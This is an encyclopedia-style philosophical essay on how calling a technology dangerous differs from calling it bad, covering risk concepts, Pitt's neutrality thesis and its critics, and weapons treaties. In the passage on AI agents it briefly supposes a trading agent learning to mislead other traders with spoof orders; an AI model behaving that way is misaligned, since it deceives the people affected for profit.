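# The difference between a dangerous technology and a bad one

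## What "dangerous" and "bad" say about a technology

People call a technology dangerous when they think it can do serious harm, and bad when they condemn it for being poorly made, doing more harm than good, or serving an end that is itself wrong. They often move from one judgement to the other in arguments about guns, fuels, medicines and, lately, artificial intelligence (AI). But a technology can be dangerous without being bad. A chainsaw is dangerous, for example, but hardly anyone who heats a house with wood thinks it is a bad thing to own. How the two judgements are related is a question for the philosophy of risk, ethics and product safety law.

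Someone who says only that a technology is dangerous hasn't specified who is likely to get hurt, who is using it, under what conditions, or what it is being compared with. A motorcycle mostly endangers its rider, while a lorry mostly endangers other people on the road. The speaker might be picturing the technology in the hands of a pharmacist or a toddler. A gas stove is much more dangerous in a sealed caravan than in an airy kitchen. A ladder is dangerous compared with a staircase but safe compared with a stack of chairs.

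Wheatley, in the 2024 blog post *Binary humans, nuanced AI*, concludes that "Is X safe?" is never a well-formed question by itself. The safety of cars depends on the car, the driver, the roads and the other people on them; the safety of chemicals depends on which chemical, how hot, how much and how people handle it. Safety does depend on such details, but the conclusion is a little strong, because a speaker can leave them out and still be understood. A guest who is warned that the cellar stairs are dangerous understands that they are more dangerous than most stairs for someone using them in the dark. Misunderstandings arise when speaker and listener fill in the details differently, which is more likely with a technology that few people have handled. The study of everyday English by Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, fits this account. They found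 that people often use "safe", "secure" and "risky" in the comparative and seldom attach numbers to risk, and they took the comparatives as evidence against reading the adjectives as all-or-nothing.

### Hazard, exposure, risk and danger

A *hazard* is a property of a thing that can cause harm, such as the toxicity of a solvent or the charge in a capacitor, whether or not anyone goes near it. *Exposure* is contact between the hazard and somebody it could harm, and it varies by the number of people, the dose, and the duration. *Risk* combines the likelihood of harm, given the actual exposure, with how severe the harm would be.

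A calculation shows how these differ. In his talk *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a substance that gives a liver cancer to 0.5% of the people who come into contact with it, while almost nobody else gets the disease. If all 1,000 inhabitants of a town come into contact with it, the expected number of cases is 1,000 × 0.005, or 5. If a plant instead keeps the substance in closed tanks, and only the 20 inhabitants who work there handle it, the expected number is 20 × 0.005, or 0.1, which is one case in every ten such towns. The chance of the cancer for an inhabitant picked at random drops from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10,000, although the substance is just as hazardous and the cancer just as severe. Each of the 20 workers still has a 1 in 200 chance, so the risk differs from person to person.

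A thing is *dangerous* if it is liable to cause serious harm under conditions that people can expect to occur. A hazard alone is not enough. A grand piano would kill a person it fell on, but nobody calls pianos dangerous, because they rarely fall on people. A thing can be dangerous even when nobody is currently exposed to it. A loaded pistol in a bedside drawer is dangerous on a day when no child opens the drawer, because children do open drawers. Danger also does not depend on what anyone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a person who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain, but she runs no risk of poisoning, since the grass snake has no poison.

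Engineers can therefore make a dangerous thing safer by removing the hazard, for example by replacing a flammable material with one that will not burn. The encyclopedia calls this inherent safety. They can also leave the hazard in place and lower the risk, by keeping sparks away and installing fire extinguishers. Engineers prefer to remove the hazard where they can, because as long as it is there, an unforeseen chain of events may set it off. The town with the closed tanks still has the hazard, so its risk stays low only while the tanks remain intact.

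"Risk" has other technical meanings, which cause a fair amount of confusion. The encyclopedia lists five, and smoking illustrates most of them: lung cancer is a risk (the unwanted event), smoking is a risk (its cause), and the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life is about 50% (its probability). Professional risk analysts usually mean probability multiplied by severity, a usage that entered their field with a 1975 American study of reactor safety. Hansson calls the attempt to impose any one of these meanings on everybody "linguistic imperialism".

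The definition uses "taken together with" instead of multiplying probability by harm because it should not settle in advance whether extra caution about large disasters is reasonable. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies amounts to 0.001 expected deaths, while a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die together amounts to 0.0005. On the analysts' measure, the second threat is half as large as the first, but somebody who dreads large disasters may still prefer to face the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this kind of caution as morally reasonable, though that is open to argument.

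### Three senses of "bad", and "wrong to build"

A kitchen knife whose blade snaps on a carrot is *bad of its kind*, meaning that it fails at what knives are for or that its maker made it worse than it should be. Philosophers treat "This is a good knife" as a claim about goodness in a particular respect, here cutting, and "bad knife" works the same way. This sense of "bad" can be very different from "dangerous", because the sharpness that makes a knife dangerous also makes it a good knife.

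Leaded household paint can work very well as paint, since it covers well and lasts. But it also poisons small children who swallow the flakes, and unleaded paint is good enough for a nursery wall. Leaded paint is *bad on balance* because it does more harm than good compared with unleaded paint. That judgment depends on the alternative, and it might be different if the only other choice were a bare wall that would rot and collapse on the family.

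A loaded die is *bad in purpose* because somebody made it to cheat. That is true even if it lands on six whenever its owner wants and never costs anyone more than the price of a drink.

*Wrong to build* is a judgement on the act of making or releasing a technology at a given time. An owner who opens a new lift to the public before anyone has tested the brakes does wrong, even if the brakes turn out to be perfect. Once the brakes have been inspected, the owner can open the same lift without doing wrong. The Stanford entry on risk describes a similar case, in which somebody sends a heavy load across a bridge without reinforcing it, at a 50% risk of collapse, and the bridge holds. A theory that judges decisions only by their actual outcomes has to approve of this one, but most people object to the decision to take the risk.

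Hansson thinks that many public quarrels over technology come from confusing such judgements. He argues that risks are "taken, run, or imposed" and do not simply exist. Experts tend to use "risk" as a noun and discuss how large it is, while members of the public often object to the act of *risking* an unlikely calamity that would harm other people. An expert who responds with a lower estimate of the risk is addressing how dangerous the technology is, but the objection is about whether it is right to take that risk.

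### Why the two words run together

"Dangerous" is not a purely descriptive word like "heavy". Philosophers call a term *thick* if it both describes and evaluates, and *thin* if it evaluates while describing little or nothing. "Good", "bad" and "wrong" are thin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives "courageous" as an example of a thick term, because someone who calls Jane courageous praises her and also describes her as willing to face risk. The philosopher Niklas Möller argued that risk and safety are also thick concepts and that no purely descriptive concept can replace them, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects.

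Like "risk", "dangerous" should involve a value judgement as well as facts, since its definition contains the word "harm", and harm is bad for whoever suffers it. No instrument measures harm directly. A drug that puts people to sleep within a minute harms a lorry driver but is exactly what an anaesthetist wants. The chemistry is the same, so telling the two cases apart requires a view about what is bad for drivers and for patients. Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, rejects both the view that physical facts alone determine risk and the view that risk is a social construction independent of them. He concludes that risk involves both facts and values, and that each of those views leaves out half of a complicated concept.

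An engineer can define "dangerous" for electrical equipment as "above a certain voltage" and apply the word by reading a meter, without considering values. But somebody chose that voltage because of what current does to a heart, and the rule doesn't help with other cases, such as a machine that shocks nobody but leaves its users unable to stop using it. To decide whether that machine is dangerous, a person has to know what the word is for. This is close to the position of philosophers who think nobody can separate the descriptive part of a thick concept from the evaluative part and work with the descriptive part alone. Others think the separation is possible, and the dispute continues.

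If "dangerous" contains an evaluation, perhaps a dangerous thing is bad after all, by the very meaning of the word. The philosopher Philippa Foot made an argument of this shape about "rude" in 1958, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out at length. Anything that causes offence by indicating lack of respect is rude, she held, and to call a thing rude is to condemn it, so that a plain description leads straight to a condemnation. The parallel argument about a technology would run like this:

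1. It is liable to cause serious harm under conditions that people can expect.
2. So it is dangerous.
3. So it is bad in a way.
4. So it is bad.

The step from 1 to 2 is the definition. Philosophers of language disagree about the step from 2 to 3. Most of them think that thick terms express their evaluation as part of what they mean, and point out that it is odd to call an act "cruel and not bad in any way for it". The same construction sounds less odd with "dangerous". A mountaineer can say that the north face is dangerous and none the worse for it, and football commentators use "a dangerous striker" as a compliment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses similar reversals, such as "frugal", which is usually praise but is a criticism of somebody whose main job is to dispense hospitality. Defenders of the majority view have replies, for instance that the speaker in such cases means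 something other than what the word means. Another reading seems simpler here. The encyclopedia allows that a term may have one evaluation embedded in its meaning, while a broader evaluation of the thing as a whole comes only from the way people normally use the term. The evaluation embedded in "dangerous" would be that harm is bad for the person harmed. Condemning the mountain or the machine would be a common and often justified habit of speech.

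This dispute matters little to the relation between danger and badness. Even on the majority view, calling something dangerous implies only that it is bad in a way (step 3), and step 4 does not follow from that. Suppose that an operation kills 2 patients in 100 and that the illness, left untreated, kills 40. The operation is dangerous, and a surgeon who denied it would be deceiving her patients. It is also very good for them, because 38 more in every 100 survive than would without it. If a drug then came along that cured every patient and harmed none, the operation would be just as dangerous as before, but it would become a bad treatment because patients would have a better alternative.

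### Counting against a thing and condemning it

An operation's 2-in-100 risk of death is a consideration against it, while "do not operate" is a verdict, which has to take account of every consideration on both sides. A consideration can be weighty without settling the verdict, and it still matters when others outweigh it. If the surgeon could get the same result by a method that killed 1 in 100, she should switch, and the lower risk would be the only reason to do so. The risk is also why she has to inform the patient and ask for consent.

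The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk draws the same distinction in terms of rights. It proposes that each person has a *prima facie* right, one that other considerations can override, not to have her health or property put at risk by other people's actions. This right cannot be absolute. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises each resident's chance of dying, and if every resident had a veto, driving and much of social life would be impossible. The right must therefore be overridden quite often, and the entry admits that it is hard to say when. For Hansson, whoever imposes a risk must justify exposing this particular person, his "Ms Smith", to it, as well as showing that the risk is acceptable as an impersonal quantity. People who add up benefits and harms across a whole population will reject that requirement, but they can still agree that the danger to Ms Smith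 counts for something before the adding up begins.

Danger counts against a technology but doesn't by itself make it bad, and a technology can be bad for reasons unrelated to danger. A technology can therefore be only dangerous, only bad, both, or neither.

| | Bad | Not bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | Lead paint in a nursery (bad on balance, compared with unleaded paint) | A sharp chainsaw with a working brake |
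| **Not dangerous** | A loaded die (bad in purpose) | A wooden spoon |

The entries assume ordinary conditions and the sense of "bad" given in brackets. If someone gave the chainsaw to a six-year-old, most people would want to change an entry, but it is not obvious that the chainsaw's should change, because the mistake was giving it to a child.

Confusion also arises because people often use the same words to judge a single object, a kind of object, a use and a policy. People have judged car airbags in all four ways. A driver whose airbag has a torn seam can call it a bad airbag without criticizing airbags in general. Before airbags went into cars in large numbers, around 1990, engineers ran crash tests with dummies that stood in for infants, pregnant women and people of many weights. According to the encyclopedia, inflating airbags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly in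 minor ways, until engineers studied real accidents and improved the design. Those injuries were evidence about airbags as a kind, because airbags without defects caused them. A parent who fixes a rear-facing baby seat in front of a live airbag is using a good device dangerously. A government that requires airbags in every new car adopts a policy on behalf of millions of people, most of whom it will never consult. That policy could be a mistake even if every airbag were well made, or wise even though some airbags hurt people. Evidence for one of these judgements often bears on another, but anyone who uses it that way has to argue for the connection.

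Hardly anyone denies that danger matters when judging a technology, but people disagree about how it matters and what to weigh it against. Defenders of the neutrality thesis hold that artifacts have no moral value of their own, so only people and their uses of a dangerous thing can be good or bad. Others weigh danger against benefits, as one might compare the people fire has killed with the people it has kept warm and fed. A third view, found in product-liability law, treats danger as a fault only when it is unreasonable, meaning that it is more than users expect or more than the product's usefulness and the available alternatives justify. The law calls a product "defective" when a fault in its manufacture, design or warning makes its maker liable for harm. Still others hold that enough danger makes it wrong to build or release a technology, even one that works well and has a good purpose.

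## The view that only uses are bad, and the case that some artifacts are

Many people who build, sell or study technology accept the neutrality thesis. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) collects some examples. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which its owner can use either to build a house or to crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry wrote that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas, and that torturers have used pop music. People assert the thesis far more often than they argue for it, but the American philosopher Joseph Pitt defended it at length in a 2014 chapter named after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill".

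Pitt claims that artifacts *cannot* have moral values, which is stronger than claiming that they usually have none. His critics can therefore agree with him about hammers and wooden spoons, and need only one convincing counterexample to refute him. Heyndels points out that the counterexample could be imaginary.

### Pitt's argument

Pitt defines a value as "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs" by a person or group, which moves them to act. A father who values his children's safety prefers a world in which they are safe, and so he objects when a company plans a nuclear power plant next door. The plant itself prefers nothing and endorses nothing. Heyndels, following an earlier reconstruction by the philosopher Boaz Miller, sets out the argument in roughly this form:

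1. An artifact can embody moral values only if somebody can identify those values in it empirically.
2. Nobody can identify moral values in an artifact empirically.
3. So artifacts do not embody moral values.

Pitt supports premise 2 by imagining the plans for a road bridge. A number beside a double-headed arrow gives the height of the bridge above the road, and another number gives the depth of the roadbed. He sees no principled reason to call one of these numbers a human value and the other a mere measurement. At the site he finds bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. People also disagree about what an object stands for. At his university, the president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players may see it as a step towards a professional career.

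Pitt says less in support of premise 1. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller traces the premise to Pitt's pragmatism. Pragmatists regard a distinction as empty unless drawing it affects somebody's life. On that view, a value that nobody could detect in a bridge would make no difference to anyone.

Pitt allows that artifacts are value-laden in a trivial sense. An engineer who chooses a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling has to weigh cost against safety when she decides how sure she must be that the ceiling is safe. But people weigh values in all their decisions, including what to cook for dinner. If "value-laden" means only that somebody made choices, Pitt thinks the claim is true but uninteresting.

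Pitt (2004), in *Ethical Colonialism*, accepts that the contraceptive pill gave women more control over their lives and that new artifacts open up new possibilities for action. But he denies that the pill therefore has norms built into it. By his account, the researcher who developed it wanted to regularize women's cycles so that they could have more children. If the pill carried the norms of its origin, they would be the opposite of the ones his opponents admire. He also argues that an object can affect what people do without being an agent, as a tree does when he has to walk around it.

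### How a neutralist can call a gun dangerous

Somebody who thinks only uses are bad can still call a loaded pistol dangerous, because danger is a *disposition*, a way a thing would behave under certain conditions. Glass is fragile, for example, because it would break if somebody dropped it. A loaded pistol is dangerous because it would drive a bullet through a body if somebody pulled the trigger. That is a fact about powder, springs and steel, and a technician can confirm it by firing the pistol into a block of gelatine.

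"Dangerous" also involves harm and the conditions that people can expect, neither of which is inside the pistol. The neutralist can treat these as facts about people: bullets kill people, people want to live, and some people pull triggers. The danger then comes from the pistol's physical make-up and ordinary facts about its surroundings, while moral badness belongs only to whoever misuses it. On this view, no amount of danger makes an artifact morally bad, so a hydrogen bomb is morally no worse than a teaspoon.

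Neutralists can also keep most everyday uses of "bad". They can call a pistol that jams a bad pistol, because their thesis concerns only moral value. They can read "pistols are bad on balance" as a summary of what people do with pistols, compared with what they would do without them, and "bad in purpose" as a description of the person who had the purpose. They can also say that someone does wrong by building a weapon, because building is an act.

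But calling the pistol dangerous raises a problem for premise 2, because danger has no colour or weight either. People infer it from tests and from what they know about the people nearby. If danger is real even though nobody can point to it on a drawing, Pitt's failure to find a value there doesn't prove much. He could reply that the technician can test for danger with only a pistol and some gelatine, while anyone who looks for a moral value has to ask about human beings. His critics think that facts about human beings can be part of what an artifact is.

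### Replies from materials and design

Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* describes a traditional view in ethics that only agents and their acts can be morally judged. If this view is right, calling a gun morally bad and calling it morally neutral are both category mistakes, and the whole dispute would be pointless. Someone who holds this view rejects Pitt's wording but can accept nearly everything he says about blame.

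Miller thinks that Pitt relies too heavily on a definition. If values are endorsements, and only people endorse things, then no evidence about artifacts could count against Pitt's thesis. Miller proposes instead that a value is anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. Heyndels also objects to Pitt's definition. Fairness is something people endorse, he says, so it can't also be their act of endorsing it.

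Miller then gives conditions under which an artifact embodies a value. Its function must involve a value, it must need certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features must have no other reasonable justification. A road sign that warns of danger meets these conditions, because its shape and reflective surface help to keep drivers safe. A flashing sign that distracted drivers from the hazard would not embody safety, even with the same words on it. Miller also imagines a phone chip with circuits that are useful only for making selfies more attractive, which he thinks would embody social and aesthetic values.

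To apply these conditions, an investigator has to ask why a feature is there. Miller admits that this takes reasoning as well as observation, but points out that science does too. Without theory, J. J. Thomson's report of the electron would have been little more than a description of water drops behaving oddly near charged plates.

Pitt can reply that justifications belong to people. Asking whether a feature has "no other reasonable justification" means asking what a sensible designer might have wanted, so the answer describes designers. Heyndels, who agrees with Miller's conclusion, thinks this reply works against several of Miller's arguments. A neutralist can accept that only certain materials will convey a warning and still hold that the materials themselves are neutral with respect to the warning.

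In *Can technology embody values?*, a chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's volume, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) argue that an artifact's value should be one it has for its own sake, partly because of its relation to other things. They reject usefulness because a knife's usefulness for cutting gives nobody a reason to cut. They also reject value that an object would have in complete isolation, since an artifact depends on people for its function. A rare stamp may have the kind of value they are looking for, but nobody designed its rarity into it, so they count only the values that come from an artifact's designed properties.

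Kroes and van de Poel's main example is a sea dike. Its function is to protect people from flooding, which is hard to separate from the value of safety, whereas a knife's function is to cut, which people can do for many ends, from feeding a child to murder. They conclude that the dike embodies safety. They distinguish this *embodied* value from *realized* value, which depends on the circumstances of its use. If the authorities let a well-designed dike decay until the sea breaks through, it has failed to keep people safe because of poor upkeep, even though its design had the potential to protect them.

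Pitt might answer that, without the engineers' intentions, a dike is only a long bank of clay. His critics would agree, but add that it would then no longer be a dike. On their account, a technical artifact has a dual nature, as a physical object and as a thing with a function. Heyndels supports this with the example of a malfunctioning hammer. Physics can describe how the head flies off, but not that hammers are supposed to keep their heads on. Engineers routinely describe artifacts by their functions.

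The dispute is partly about the word "artifact." If it means only the physical object, Pitt is right, because a lump of steel has no purpose. If it means the object together with its function, then artifacts have purposes, and some purposes are wicked. The second meaning fits better with how people talk, including Pitt. His examples are guns and bridges, and it is hard to explain what makes something a gun without mentioning what it is for.

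### What an artifact makes easy, and functions nobody intended

Designers' intentions are an awkward basis for saying that artifacts embody values, however, because a designer may have died without leaving notes and an artifact's purpose can change. The philosopher Michael Klenk raised both problems in 2021 and proposed relying instead on *affordances*, the actions that an artifact makes more likely in given circumstances. A flat handle on a door makes people likely to push, and a loaded pistol on the table during a quarrel makes a killing more likely. People can identify these effects without knowing what the designer intended. They also have reasons to welcome or regret them, so Klenk concludes that artifacts embody values.

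Pitt had already accepted much of this in 2004, when he wrote that new artifacts create possibilities for action, though he held that responsibility for those possibilities remains with people. He could add that an affordance is different from its value, since a pistol makes shooting easier but somebody still has to judge whether the shooting is murder or self-defence. Another problem with Klenk's account is that it may give artifacts too many values. A bread knife makes it easier to slice a loaf, but also to stab someone. Anyone who wants to count only the slicing has to specify which circumstances are normal.

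Heyndels keeps the idea of function but doesn't limit it to what designers intended. An *aetiological* function is an effect that explains why a thing exists or continues to exist, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. A *system* function is whatever a thing contributes to a larger system. People may intend either kind of function or be unaware of it, which makes four types.

| | Somebody intends it | Nobody intends it |
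|---|---|---|
| **Explains why the thing exists or persists** | A dike protects people from floods | A totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity, though its members don't realize it |
| **Contributes to a larger system** | A dike works with pumps and canals to control water | A camera that fails to follow dark-skinned faces adds to social inequality |

The camera was a Hewlett-Packard model that caused a controversy in 2009, when a widely watched video showed it tracking a white woman's face but not a black man's. Heyndels argues that such a product goes against the value of fairness because of what it contributes to, whether or not anyone at the company intended it. Researchers can establish that contribution, he argues, with data, statistics and a proper check of other explanations. Historians do similar work when they establish what a designer intended, as do anthropologists when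 they discover what a totem pole does for a tribe. He concludes that Premise 2 is false because people can identify functions empirically, and values through them.

This reply covers unplanned harms, which matter a good deal when people judge new technology. It also gives Pitt his best chance to object. Heyndels admits that the notion of a system function is extremely inclusive. A water bottle on a desk contributes to its owner's health, and also to her family, her employer and the world economy. If every contribution counted, nearly every artifact would embody nearly every value, and Pitt could repeat that the claim is trivial. Heyndels can reply that only well-documented contributions to harmful systems should count against an artifact. But somebody has to decide which systems are harmful, and Pitt would say that the values come from that decision.

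The camera also can't do its job for many of the people who might buy it, so it is a bad camera whatever one thinks about embodied values. Heyndels and Pitt would largely agree about whom to blame. Heyndels holds people, including designers who should have known better, responsible for the values of artifacts.

### The thesis taken less literally, and machines that choose

Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, think that Pitt's search for values in the pavement misses the point, because nobody believes that justice is literally attached to a hammer. They read the neutrality thesis figuratively, as the claim that a technology's design gives no reason to expect its effects to accord with a value. A critic then has to show that the design alone makes certain effects likely, but doesn't have to show that anybody can see or weigh a value.

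This reading makes it much harder to fully separate danger from badness. If avoiding harm is a moral value, as Swoboda and Lauwaert assume, then a dangerous design is already a reason to expect effects that go against a value. A neutralist who calls the pistol dangerous therefore seems to have given up the figurative thesis. It doesn't follow that the pistol is bad, because the same design may also protect its owner. The neutralist can return to the literal thesis, which is easier to defend, but hardly any critic has disputed it.

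Swoboda and Lauwaert also argue that AI differs from the technologies philosophers usually discuss. For Pitt, values show in choices. Swoboda and Lauwaert imagine a customer in a bookshop who could easily steal a book he can't afford. If he is honest, he ranks buying the book, or leaving without it, above stealing. A bridge ranks nothing, so Pitt can say that only its architect had values. But an artificial agent, meaning software that pursues goals in some environment with little supervision, does select among options.

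Two common ways to build an agent are reinforcement learning and prompting a language model. In reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. Engineers can influence its later choices through what they reward. With a language model, a program describes the situation in words, carries out the action the model returns, and then describes the new situation. Engineers can add moral instructions to the text. An agent that trades on a financial market, for instance, might learn to mislead other traders by placing large orders and cancelling them, unless it ranks honesty above profit.

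Swoboda and Lauwaert report that agents with a component of this kind behaved more ethically in text-based games than agents without one. This is good evidence for the figurative claim, at least in games, because changing the design changed the conduct people could expect. It bears less on Pitt's literal claim. A satnav ranks routes by travel time, but few people would say it values punctuality. Swoboda and Lauwaert take a functional view, on which values are whatever sorts the options and so guides the choice. For Pitt, values require an individual who endorses something, and he can say that the engineers did the endorsing when they set the reward. That answer is less convincing when a ranking emerges from training and no engineer wrote or foresaw it.

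They go too far, though, in saying that attempts to align AI with human values would be conceptually impossible if the neutrality thesis were true. A neutralist could do the same engineering and describe it as making machines act in ways that people value.

### Gas chambers, dynamite and low bridges

The Nazi death camps are the hardest case for Pitt. Miller relies on Eric Katz's analysis of the camps' equipment. The furnaces had more chambers than those in ordinary crematoria, so that the staff could burn bodies faster. They had no ornament and mixed the ashes of different people, because there would be no mourners. The gas chambers combined efficient killing with secrecy. These features meet Miller's conditions, since nobody can offer a decent justification for them. They also meet Heyndels's, because the original purpose and the actual use were equally evil.

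Pitt can say that the evil lay in the people who ordered, designed and ran the camps. They were evil, but it seems strange to call the gas chambers themselves neutral. Danger does not explain what is wrong with them. A chamber that a shipping company uses to kill insects in cargo can also kill a person who gets locked inside. The hazard may be much the same, but the gas chambers in the camps existed to murder people.

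Miller also argues, less successfully, that if death camps were neutral, they would need to have good uses as well as bad ones, and an engineer would have to weigh the two before refusing to build them. But "neutral" need not mean that good and bad uses balance. A neutralist can say that a death camp has no value of its own, but that building one is monstrous because every use anyone can expect of it is monstrous.

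The two sides also accuse each other of helping people escape blame. Pitt worries that talk of bad machines lets people blame the machines. Miller replies that arms dealers use the neutrality thesis to escape blame. He also cites Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who presented himself at Nuremberg as concerned only with technical matters. People can abuse either view, so these abuses don't show which is true.

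Dynamite is a better case for Pitt. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend it for killing people, though people have used it for that. Kroes and van de Poel rely on the designer's intentions, so they would not say that it embodies killing. Heyndels, however, thinks it plausible that an artifact with a good original purpose comes to embody a different value if most of its later uses are blameworthy. It is unclear how to count those uses. A quarry may use thousands of sticks in a year and a murderer only one, so most uses of dynamite are probably not blameworthy, but someone who counted deaths might judge it differently. Dynamite is dangerous on either count, and it was just as dangerous before anyone misused it.

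The most famous example, and the most doubtful, comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. He argued in 1980 that the New York planner Robert Moses ordered unusually low bridges over the Long Island parkways so that buses could not pass under them. Black New Yorkers, many of whom relied on public transport, would then find it hard to reach the beaches. Winner took his evidence from Robert Caro's biography of Moses. Bernward Joerges later disputed that evidence, as did Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper.

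Heyndels says the history doesn't matter to the thesis, because a planner *could* build such bridges. That is correct, but doubt about the history is useful for comparing the accounts. Suppose Moses had an innocent reason for the low bridges, but they still kept bus passengers away. On an account that depends on the designer's intentions, the bridges would not embody racism. Klenk could still object to them, because they would make the beach easy to reach by car and hard to reach by bus. Heyndels could too, if researchers showed that the bridges added to inequality. So applying the intention accounts requires evidence from archives, and applying the others requires evidence about who got to the beach.

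Pitt points out that bus makers might have responded with lower buses, which would have let the passengers reach the beach. Miller replies that concrete lasts. A city can repeal a racist rule quickly, but replacing dozens of bridges takes years and a great deal of money. He also cites the New York subway, whose builders could have planned for passengers who can't climb stairs. Providing for them now would mean digging up much of the network. Miller answers the charge of triviality in the same way, since a choice about a bridge, unlike one about dinner, may constrain people for a century. This is a good reply, but it shows only that the effects of the choice last, so Pitt can still say that the bridges themselves never contained values.

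### Can something be bad without being dangerous?

Some cities put spikes on benches, or divide them with high bars, to stop homeless people from sleeping there. Heyndels treats the spiked bench as an artifact with a morally objectionable purpose. Miller says the bars often go unnoticed, because most people who sit on a bench for ten minutes have no reason to wonder about them.

The bars are harder to judge than the spikes. An armrest in the middle of a bench also helps old people stand up, which is a reasonable justification for it, so it may fail Miller's last condition. It is hard to think of such a justification for a row of spikes. Two cities could install identical benches, one to help the elderly and the other to drive people away, and accounts based on intention would imply different judgments of them. Pitt would take this as support for his view that the value is not in the bench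 itself.

A city might install bars on a bench purely to keep homeless people away, and make them smooth enough not to injure anyone. If "harm" means bodily injury, the bench is not dangerous. Its purpose may still be bad, since many people think it is wrong to drive someone from the only place he has to lie down. The bench would then be bad but not dangerous, like the loaded die.

Someone might object that this definition of harm is too narrow. A man who can't use the bench may sleep on cold ground or not sleep at all, and excluding people from public places harms them. If those harms are serious, the bench is dangerous after all, because they are also easy to foresee. This wider definition has some merit, since exposure on a winter night can kill. But it makes "dangerous" cover a great deal. An unfair exam, a misleading contract and a badly placed bus stop could all qualify, and anyone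 who calls the bench dangerous will probably have to explain that it won't injure the people who sit on it.

Even under the widest definition, something can be bad without being dangerous. If the city's contractor made the bars so low that people slept on the bench as comfortably as before, the bench would harm nobody, and nobody could expect it to, but the city would still have had it made for an objectionable purpose. Accounts differ on whether the bench itself would be bad. Kroes and van de Poel tie embodied value to the potential to realize that value, so they would have little reason to say that the harmless bench embodies exclusion. Pitt would blame the city council, not the bench. But the bench would be "bad in purpose", like the loaded die, because of what it was made to do, even though it fails to do it.

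### How weapons law separates the two

Weapons treaties have to distinguish dangerous things from forbidden ones. Chlorine is poisonous, and German troops released it at Ypres in 1915, but waterworks also disinfect drinking water with it and factories use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, counts a toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

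The same tank of chlorine can be lawful at a waterworks and become a chemical weapon if its owner plans to release it over a village. Similarly, police may use tear gas against rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. This fits the neutralist view that only uses are bad, because the chemical stays the same and whether it is prohibited depends on what people intend to do with it.

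But the convention also covers munitions and devices specifically designed to cause death or other harm by releasing such chemicals. Here lawyers look at what the object was made for, much as Kroes and van de Poel do. An inspector can learn a good deal about that from the object itself, such as a shell with room for liquid and a small charge to scatter it. This partly supports Heyndels' claim that people can identify functions empirically.

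A 1995 protocol on blinding lasers takes the same approach. It prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. Armies also use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some of these can damage the eyes of anyone who looks into the beam. The protocol does not prohibit these lasers for that reason. It exempts blinding that is incidental to legitimate use, but requires states to take feasible precautions against it.

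The drafters banned blinding lasers because they found the design's purpose unacceptable, not because of how severe the harm is. Rifles remain legal, though most people would consider killing a soldier worse than blinding him. A commander who promised to use a blinding laser only as a range-finder would still break the rule, whereas owning chlorine is legal as long as the intended use and the quantity are permitted.

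Pitt could accept all of this. States may ban a design because inspectors can check designs more easily than intentions, or because they expect soldiers to misuse it. A treaty sets out what states may do, and a rule against using a weapon need not imply that the weapon has a moral value. The two treaties do show, however, that lawmakers can knowingly leave very dangerous things legal and prohibit others that are less deadly.

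### Danger in the design

How dangerous an artifact is depends on its design as well as its user. The neutrality thesis is consistent with this, though people who say "it's how you use it" sometimes deny it. A pharmacist can put the same pills in a bottle with a child-resistant cap or in one that a three-year-old can open. Even if parents are equally careful with both, the second bottle is more dangerous. Its designer could have expected that some parents would leave it within a child's reach, and courts treat some failures to guard against such carelessness as design defects.

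The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek goes further and argues that an artifact can change the person who uses it. In a passage Miller quotes, he says that a gun makes its holder a potential gunman and his opponent a potential victim, so agency lies in the person and the gun together. Miller finds this hard to establish because people's experiences differ. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years as a non-combat soldier, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero when he carried a gun as a teenager, and he knew he would pull the trigger sooner or later if he kept carrying it.

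Their experiences show that a gun's effect on people depends on who carries it and where, not that it has no effect. The rifle could have killed somebody whatever Miller felt about it, because it was made with that capacity. How likely it was to kill anyone depended on the rifle, Miller, the army and the place. Adding a safety catch makes the weapon less dangerous for both men, but doesn't settle whether either of them has a good reason to carry it.

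## The view that danger is one cost to be weighed

People who carry guns and people who object to carrying them usually disagree about whether the protection is worth the danger. Many economists and utilitarians judge every technology by this kind of comparison. They always count danger against a technology, but they call the technology bad only if its harms exceed its benefits compared with a stated alternative.

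Someone can hold this view without deciding whether artifacts have values of their own. Pitt and his critics could both add up the harms and benefits of a bridge. The view fits less well with the loaded die, which has a bad purpose but does hardly any harm.

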